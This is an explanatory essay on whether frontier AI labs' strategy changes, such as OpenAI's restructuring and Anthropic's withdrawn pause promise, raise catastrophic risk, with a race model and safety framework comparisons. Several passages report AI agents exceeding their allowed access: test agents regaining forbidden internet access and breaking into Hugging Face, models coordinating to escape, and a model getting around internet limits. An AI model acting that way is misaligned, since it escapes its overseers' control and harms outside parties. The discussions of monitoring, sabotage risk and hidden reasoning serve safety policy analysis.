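# Whether a change in an AI lab's strategy raises catastrophic risk, and which safety protocols should constrain AGI research

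## What a change of strategy is, and how it could raise catastrophic risk

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic began with a declared mission to make advanced AI safe and have since grown into large commercial businesses, and several labs have loosened earlier safety promises. Critics hold that changes like these raise the risk of a catastrophe. Others think the risk is roughly unchanged because rivals would have gone ahead anyway, and some argue that having paying customers makes a lab safer. People on every side use words like "strategy" and "risk" loosely, so it helps to define them before weighing the arguments.

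### The terms

Most of these labs say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. A single system that could replace a software engineer, an accountant and a research chemist, without anyone rebuilding it for each job, would qualify. Definitions vary, and OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is stricter because it requires the system to do better than people and to work largely on its own.

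Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether through misuse, accident or an AI system that works against its makers' wishes. The usual example is a pandemic caused by a small group that uses a model to create a pathogen it could not have made unaided. Much of the harm people now sue AI companies over, such as psychological manipulation by chatbots, is serious but falls outside this definition.

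A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that trigger extra safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is typical. According to METR's extracts, a model reaches it when it gives meaningful help to a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI has promised not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a more dangerous "Critical"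 model, it has also promised safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks; four more have joined them since, and by December 2025 METR could count twelve published policies. Nine of the twelve contain conditions for halting a release and eight contain conditions for halting development. All twelve contain terms for updating the policy. A lab can therefore loosen its framework without breaking it, which matters a good deal for what follows. (California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers now also call for parts of what these policies contain.)

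A model can do damage before it is released. Internal deployment is a lab's own use of a model, often before or without a public release, as when researchers hand their experiments to it. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the labs' frameworks had focused more on deploying finished models than on what happens during development, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. That July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing regained internet access they were not supposed to have and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. This is a case of misalignment, in which a model pursues ends, or uses means,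 that its developers did not intend. At least one of the models was unreleased, so a check at public release would have come too late.

### Four kinds of strategy shift

A strategy shift is a lasting change in a lab's ownership and funding, product focus, research direction or safety promises. A delayed launch or a two-week halt in training does not count. OpenAI has changed all four. It is useful to distinguish them because a lab can change one without the others, and because each would raise risk, if at all, in a different way.

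OpenAI, for example, changed its strategy on ownership and funding. In December 2015 its founders launched it as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Donors committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form suited it (OpenAI, 2019). It devised a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and everything above the cap went to the original nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Everyone who invested agreed in writing that the duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only board members without a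 financial stake could vote on decisions where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict.

Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and more than $13 billion by 2024. In late 2024, investors supplied $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article by a scholar of nonprofit accountability. OpenAI made the change in October 2025 and is now a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must consider interests beyond those of shareholders, though the board decides how much weight to give them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) held 26% of the shares at closing, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. All of them own ordinary stock, and the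 cap on returns is gone. The Foundation still appoints and can remove the company's directors, under conditions that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it had capped shareholders' returns so that it would have no incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. By that reasoning, lifting the cap brings the incentive back and raises catastrophic risk. How much it does so is less clear. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's stake after the restructuring at about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested, so a hundredfold ceiling was still a long way off (OpenAI had expected to set lower ceilings for later rounds, and those might have been closer). A cap of this kind restrains investors only when profits become enormous, but that is also when the company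 would have built something like AGI, the situation that most worried the cap's designers.

The new arrangement also ties the nonprofit's finances to the company's. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, presented this as a strength, pointing out that the more the company succeeds, the more money the nonprofit has for philanthropy (Taylor, 2025). But the nonprofit is also charged with restraining the company, and it now gains from the company's growth at every level of profit, whereas previously it collected the surplus above the cap.

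A shift in product focus is easier to see. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it could build the most value by working exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2026, Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that empowering people requires OpenAI to build products. That month OpenAI also renegotiated its contract with Microsoft so that it could work with other cloud providers. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) connected this change with OpenAI's plans to win more corporate customers and eventually list its shares. Products bring launch dates, customers who expect reliable service, and competition for the staff and computing power that safety research also needs. They also provide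 a great deal of information about how models behave in use.

Research direction can change without any customer noticing. OpenAI's leaders expect that by March 2028 AI systems may do "a significant fraction of our research" alongside the company's own researchers, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. They rejected full automation as unfulfilling and dangerous. AI self-improvement is also one of the three dangers that OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework, and METR lists automated AI research among the threats that safety frameworks most commonly cover. OpenAI is therefore deliberately working towards a capability that its own safety policy treats as hazardous. Because these systems are meant for use inside the company, a check at public release would catch little.

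That leaves safety promises, and OpenAI's most striking one is in its Charter. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

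The stop-and-assist commitment still stands on paper. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Delaware News (2025) recorded that the state's attorney general had made it a condition of the restructuring that the new corporation use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. Even the critics at Not For Private Gain list the commitment as one that survived. But the five principles that Altman published in April 2026 do not include it. They say only that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, and working with a rival on a problem is a much smaller step than giving up the race to help it win. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes further than Altman did, since he revoked nothing, although in June OpenAI (2026) named the five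 principles, rather than the Charter, as the guide to its work.

The promise is probably best described as neither kept nor broken, though OpenAI has stopped repeating it. It was always hard to enforce, because OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was value-aligned, careful, and close to AGI. OpenAI's October 2025 deal with Microsoft did include a related outside check, an independent panel that would verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. Exame reported that the two companies dropped that arrangement in April 2026, along with any formal duty on OpenAI to announce that it had reached AGI.

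Wording deserves less weight than it often gets. OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" from its description of the mission, which a writer in The Conversation regards as a significant shift. But the one-sentence mission statement in OpenAI's 2018 Charter does not contain the word either; the commitment to safety comes in the sentences after it. Anthropic gave up something more definite in February 2026, when it revised its safety framework and withdrew a promise to stop under stated conditions.

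### From a shift to a catastrophe

A change of strategy raises catastrophic risk if a catastrophe is more likely when the lab makes the change than when it does not. For that to be true, the change must alter what people at the lab do from day to day, the new practice must make a dangerous event more likely, and the behaviour of rivals must not cancel the difference. If any of these conditions fails, so does the claim, however good the evidence for the others. The sections below test the conditions against the labs' own record, the history of other hazardous industries and the incidents of 2026.

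Daily practice includes how long staff test a model, how closely they supervise it while it works, how much computing power goes to safety research and who can stop a training run. After the Hugging Face break-in, Not For Private Gain listed the decisions that OpenAI's employees had faced: how to test an unreleased model of unknown capability, what to do on finding that models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume. A new ownership structure changes daily practice only if it leads managers to decide such questions differently. Likewise, if OpenAI deleted its stop-and-assist promise tomorrow, its testing of models would not change unless staff had been planning around the day the promise might apply.

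A looser practice does not always bring more danger either, because caution reduces risk only where there is a hazard to prevent. In 2019, OpenAI hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, an early text generator (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it). Altman now calls that "a misplaced worry" and credits it with leading the company to "iterative deployment", which means releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them. He has an obvious interest in this reading, and a harmless outcome with a weak model is little evidence about models that can break into other companies' systems. Still, anyone who claims that a change in strategy raises risk has to name the event that the old practice would have prevented and the new one would allow.

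How much one lab's change of strategy raises the total risk depends on its rivals, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose five labs each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If one lab changes strategy and its own risk doubles to 2%, the total rises to about 5.9%. But if staying careful would have lost that lab its customers and researchers to a replacement with a 2% risk, the total is 5.9% either way, so the change makes the lab more dangerous without affecting the total. If the other four labs respond to the change by loosening their own practice to match, the total rises to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, nearly double the original figure.

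Which of these cases is closest to the truth is an empirical question, and the labs themselves have no clear answer. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said in a November 2026 essay that when it decides how cautious to be, it often can't tell if its rivals are being equally careful. It pointed to the September pause, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models and, by its own account, put itself at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that wants common rules for its competitors has reason to stress that disadvantage. Still, if OpenAI cannot see what its rivals are doing, its managers cannot tell whether their caution makes the world safer or only lets another lab take the lead.

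## The case that commercial pressure erodes safety practice

Many of the people who make this argument used to work at the labs. They argue that a company with customers, investors and rivals makes many small decisions about time, money and staff. Managers can defend each one, but together they lead to less testing, less safety research and fewer people willing to object. Few of these critics claim that executives set out to be reckless. Jan Leike headed OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

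Race theorists reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about culture. They argue that teams can push one another into danger even when all of them would prefer to be careful. According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, argued that even if a lab sincerely wants to be responsible, its rivals may cut corners to catch up, and so everyone speeds up.

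Either version is right only if the pressure reaches the people who test and supervise models. It could reach them through release dates, competition for computing power and staff, what a lab stands to lose by admitting that a model is dangerous, and the loss or silence of worried employees.

### Release dates and testing

Managers often set a launch date before anyone knows how long training will take. Testing comes near the end, so it loses time when training overruns. If a lab has allowed four weeks for tests and training finishes three weeks late, the lab must either delay the launch, which loses sales and may let a rival launch first, or do four weeks of testing in one. Hurried testers may miss a fault that longer tests would have found. They may also skip precautions, making the test itself dangerous.

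Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no additional security measures followed. The New York Times saw the messages, according to its report, which DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, though it recognises "a need to move faster" in improving its security.

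On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the emails. They complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). The same day, OpenAI said it had replayed the July incident through its new monitoring tools, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who already know what went wrong will tend to build monitors that catch it, so the figure probably overstates how well the tools work. Still, it suggests that the two employees were asking for something achievable.

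David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for twelve major OpenAI launches, according to the Israeli business newspaper Globes (*בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*). He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that the company falls short of the care he thinks necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He mainly criticized iterative deployment, which relies on fixing problems as they appear. He argued that a company that learns by trial and error will have errors, and that they grow more serious as the models become more capable. He pointed to a later OpenAI incident in which a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down automatically, although it should have.

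OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was bringing in more external evaluators and improving real-time monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It has done both in 2026. But pausing after an incident is still fixing problems as they appear, so it doesn't really answer his criticism.

The ignored emails point to commercial pressure because the executives gave the release date as their reason for going fast. Haste alone would not show this, since an ambitious nonprofit could also rush its tests out of scientific rivalry.

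### Computing power and staff

Chips used for safety experiments can't be used at the same time to train the next model or serve customers. A product team can estimate how much another thousand chips would earn next quarter, while a safety team can offer only a smaller chance of an accident that might never have happened, and its successes are invisible. Safety research therefore tends to lose out when managers allocate chips case by case. It tends to lose out on gifted researchers too, because work on products and new capabilities offers them quicker and more visible results. A fixed quota for safety research is the obvious defence, because managers would no longer renegotiate its share every month.

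OpenAI promised such a quota in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team was to find ways to "steer and control AI systems much smarter than us", as quoted in Fortune. OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune later reported that the team never received its 20% share. OpenAI said it was folding the team's work into its wider research effort. Altman publicly replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

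The wording of OpenAI's promise makes it hard to judge precisely whether the company kept it. Twenty per cent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 was a fixed quantity, and it had until 2027 to use it, so in principle it could have been saving most of it for later. Nobody outside the company could audit how much was used. But the promise could protect the team only if the team got compute when it needed it, and the team was short of chips and was disbanded within a year.

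John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over responsibility for safety research when the team broke up, gave a different account when he left for Anthropic in August 2024. He said he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research and that OpenAI's leaders were keen to invest in it, according to *OpenAI продовжує трясти*, a report by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal. Although departing founders are usually gracious and Schulman went to a rival to concentrate on alignment, he could have left without praising anyone, so his statement is a reason to doubt that everyone shared Leike's experience.

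Staff moves are easier to document. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic capabilities, lost two leaders in less than a year. The company moved Aleksander Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had moved to healthcare applications by April 2025. OpenAI said it had put all safety governance under a single committee, whose leaders serve one-year terms, and had spread Preparedness work across several teams. Candela cheerfully described his move as a return to building things. Even so, both senior safety officials ended up working on capabilities or products.

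### Thresholds that cost money to cross

If a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the lab has to add safeguards, which cost money and may delay the release. Yet the same lab designs the test, runs it and interprets the result.

Deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold takes judgment. To find out whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known pathogen, for example, testers have to decide how many people to recruit, how hard to push the model and how much help counts as meaningful. If the model fails at a task, they must judge whether it lacks the ability or whether better prompting would have brought it out. A finding that the model has reached the threshold may cost the company weeks of revenue, while the opposite finding has no immediate cost, so managers are likely to question an alarming result and accept a reassuring one.

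This habit can do a lot of damage without anyone lying. Suppose a test detects a dangerous model four times out of five. A lab that runs the test once will miss the danger 20% of the time. Now suppose the lab repeats the test after every alarm, stops at the first reassuring result, and concludes that the model is dangerous only after three alarms in a row. If the runs are independent, it will miss the danger 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the time, despite doing more testing.

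Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who defends looser promises, has himself remarked on the pressure to declare that thresholds have not been crossed. The Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* reports that Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, warned that both internal evaluation teams and hired outside evaluators can come under undue pressure.

Labs also have incentives to find and report dangerous capabilities. A lab that announces one advertises a powerful model, and a lab that overlooks one may face lawsuits. There is also less testimony on this point. Robinson led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and was well placed to notice doctored results, but his complaint is about pace and overconfidence.

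### Departures, dismissals and silence

An employee who thinks a model is unsafe can argue, resign or take the matter outside the company. The people who resign tend to be those who worry most, so the remaining staff are less worried on average, even if nobody changes their mind, and they put up less resistance to the next disputed launch. They also notice what happened to colleagues who objected. If they conclude that objecting is dangerous, managers hear fewer warnings and may honestly believe there is less to worry about.

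For years, departing OpenAI employees stood to lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign and told a Vox reporter about the agreement. OpenAI dropped the provision, and Altman said that he had not known about it and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. The silence of people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they were content. Kokotajlo's criticism deserves some extra weight because he was prepared to lose money for it.

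By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers, including Schulman, who had left OpenAI's work on AGI safety. Researchers have also left Anthropic, which former OpenAI safety staff founded. Mrinank Sharma, the head of its Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and warned that AI might wipe out humanity.

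This kind of testimony comes from a skewed sample, because people who are happy at work rarely publish essays about it. The best-documented dispute concerns three people who did not choose to leave.

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the technical contact for the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni wanted the industry to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research can catch up. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began investigating the leak.

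Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes what followed. OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had switched on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three, on 1 October according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, and they made it public a week later.

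By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of the three researchers a different reason for the firing. Korbak says it objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says he shared a proposal with Greenblatt only after removing company secrets and getting permission to discuss it. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny passing confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the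 leak.

OpenAI says that its investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything the three have described. It also says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not in itself a problem. It told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has declined to give more detail because it regards employment matters as private.

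Without the evidence, an outsider can't say who is right about the motive. A company has good reason to pursue a leak of its model designs. OpenAI had made a similar accusation in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The effect on other employees depends less on the motive, though. If staff cannot tell which conversations with an auditor might get them fired, it is safest for them not to talk to auditors at all. Korbak says that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a personal stake in the matter, but he asks only for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

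There is also evidence that employees can still speak. Before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by the blogger thezvi. Wang and 1,385 other people signed a letter asking the US government to pace AI development, and she guessed that they made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. The three had feared that OpenAI would break with METR, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November it gave METR and three other organisations access to internal models and systems. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September, but they still suggest that OpenAI is talking to outsiders.

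California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and blamed the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". If so, the cause may be that the technology is hard for anyone to control, or that the labs are competing with each other, whatever the culture inside each one.

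### The race model

The classic account of how competition could erode safety is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

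Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with a careful rival and to help it instead, which in these terms amounts to near-zero enmity. Investors who profit only if their own lab wins increase enmity.

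Suppose two teams know each other's capability, enmity is 0.8, and one team leads by 0.2. The leader would like to run at a safety level of 0.5, which gives it a 0.5 chance of success. Its rival can make up the 0.2 gap in capability and win by choosing a safety level just below 0.3. Winning that way is worth almost 0.3 to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.1, because the rival values the leader's success at 0.2 and the chance of that success is 0.5. So the rival chooses the lower safety level, and the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

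The pressure to cut safety ends when the leader's safety level reaches 0.25. To win, the rival would have to go down to 0.05, and winning would be worth only 0.05. Letting the leader win is worth 0.25 × 0.2, which is also 0.05, so the rival has nothing to gain by racing. In general, the leader can keep a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the rival a reason to race. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, that level is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. With a lead of 0.6, it rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. Halving the enmity to 0.4 also helps, because a lead of 0.2 then allows a safety level of 0.5. Throughout, both teams would rather avoid a disaster, and neither is naturally careless.

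The number of teams and what they know also affect the danger. The paper treats each team's capability as a random draw between zero and some maximum. With a maximum of 1 and an enmity of 0.8, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 37.5% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 79% |
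| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% |

Adding teams shrinks the leader's average margin over the runner-up, from a third of the capability range with two teams to a sixth with five. But extra teams make the race safer when capability counts for far more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field. Departures from existing labs can add teams. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, later founded Thinking Machines, which Schulman joined.

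In the model, risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because each must then choose its precautions for an average case. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" described AI developers as effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's labs are probably much closer to full knowledge, because they publish scores on shared tests and release competing models within weeks of each other. The harmful information in the model is about capability, so the result doesn't imply that labs should hide their safety practices from one another.

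The conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that safety always slows a team down. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can maintain a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.25. If it lowers the score by only a quarter of a unit, the leader can take complete precautions. And if precautions raise the score, because a more reliable model is also a better one, no team gains by cutting them and competition makes everyone safer.

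Safety work falls on both sides of this line, and a precaution can move from one side to the other. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models in late 2024, the models did better at mathematics and coding because they wrote out their working, which also let humans check what they were doing. Joshua Saxe, formerly of Meta, called this a "happy coincidence" in the Journal's report. By the summer of 2026, some lab employees were discussing models that could reason longer while writing down less. If such designs work better, keeping the record readable will slow down any lab that insists on it, which is why Balesni wanted an agreement covering the whole industry. Extra weeks of testing and closer monitoring also take time. The theoretical model therefore applies better to those precautions than to work that makes a product more dependable.

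The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This is too optimistic, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had won anything. But the model also leaves out two things that could reduce the danger: teams never see a small accident and slow down, and no government sets a minimum level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, merge or agree to hold back, any of which would lower the danger.

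In the model, a careful leader who drops out can either raise or lower the risk of disaster. If there are only two teams, the remaining one has no rival and can take every precaution. With three, the result depends on the gap between the remaining two. Suppose again that enmity is 0.8 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, so the chance of disaster is 75%. The leader's withdrawal raises that chance to 87.5% if the third team is 0.1 behind the second, but lowers it to 50% if the third team is 0.4 behind.

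## The case for staying at the frontier with looser promises

Anthropic's leaders agree that competition can make labs careless, but Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argues that a careful lab should stay among the leading labs, where it can show rivals that safeguards are practical and press them to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" and writes that its purpose is to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist.

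If he is right, a promise to stop can be dangerous, because keeping it might remove the careful lab from the frontier just as AI becomes most powerful. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026.

### The promise and its exceptions

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework from a frontier lab. For each capability threshold, it required a matching set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. If the safeguards weren't ready when a model reached the threshold, Anthropic would pause development and release until they were. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

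The promise always had an exception. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to prevent it. Version 2.0, of October 2024, made the exception much wider. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer, even an ordinary competitor, passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger. The clause was in a footnote, but according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the AI governance research institute GovAI, it made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

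Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy before 2026 too. Version 2.0 let the company wait six months instead of three before reassessing a model that it was still improving. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often rather than well. Version 2.2, of May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of outsiders getting around its safeguards. That may be correct, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic put it into effect.

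### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and dropped the promise to pause. The new policy has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks every lab should do. The second list is much more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other labs don't. The table summarises both lists from version 3.4, the July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

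| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all labs |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; propose policies for early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against theft by states |
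| Sabotage by AI systems trusted with sensitive work | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how staff monitor them | Make a strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automating AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment, pursue ambitious security projects and obtain outside review | Make a strong argument covering thieves backed by top states, malicious insiders and the AI itself |

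Anthropic weakened its commitment to stronger safeguards in the future but did not lower any already in use. Security against theft by states, for example, went from a requirement for future models to a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also abolished an early warning level for automated research, leaving only a much higher threshold. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

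The new policy omits cyber operations, which the old one listed only as a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have judged such operations unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The omission is harder to defend after the Hugging Face break-in than it was in February.

Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of public document. One is the Risk Report, which is due every three to six months and covers released models and the riskier internal ones. In each report, the company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. In the August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic called it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice. The company thought its defences were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models did have such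 misalignment. Readers learn much more from these estimates than they would from a statement that a model was below a threshold.

The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. Anthropic grades its own progress and may change the goals. One goal was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with its reward programmes for biological weapons safeguards. So Anthropic can meet a goal without a threat to stop training, though here it both set the goal and judged the result.

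Anthropic issued four more versions by July. In version 3.1, it stated that it might still consider a pause in cases the policy didn't cover. Version 3.2 gave the company's internal oversight trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4, however, reduced openness within the company. Anthropic now has to show the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it.

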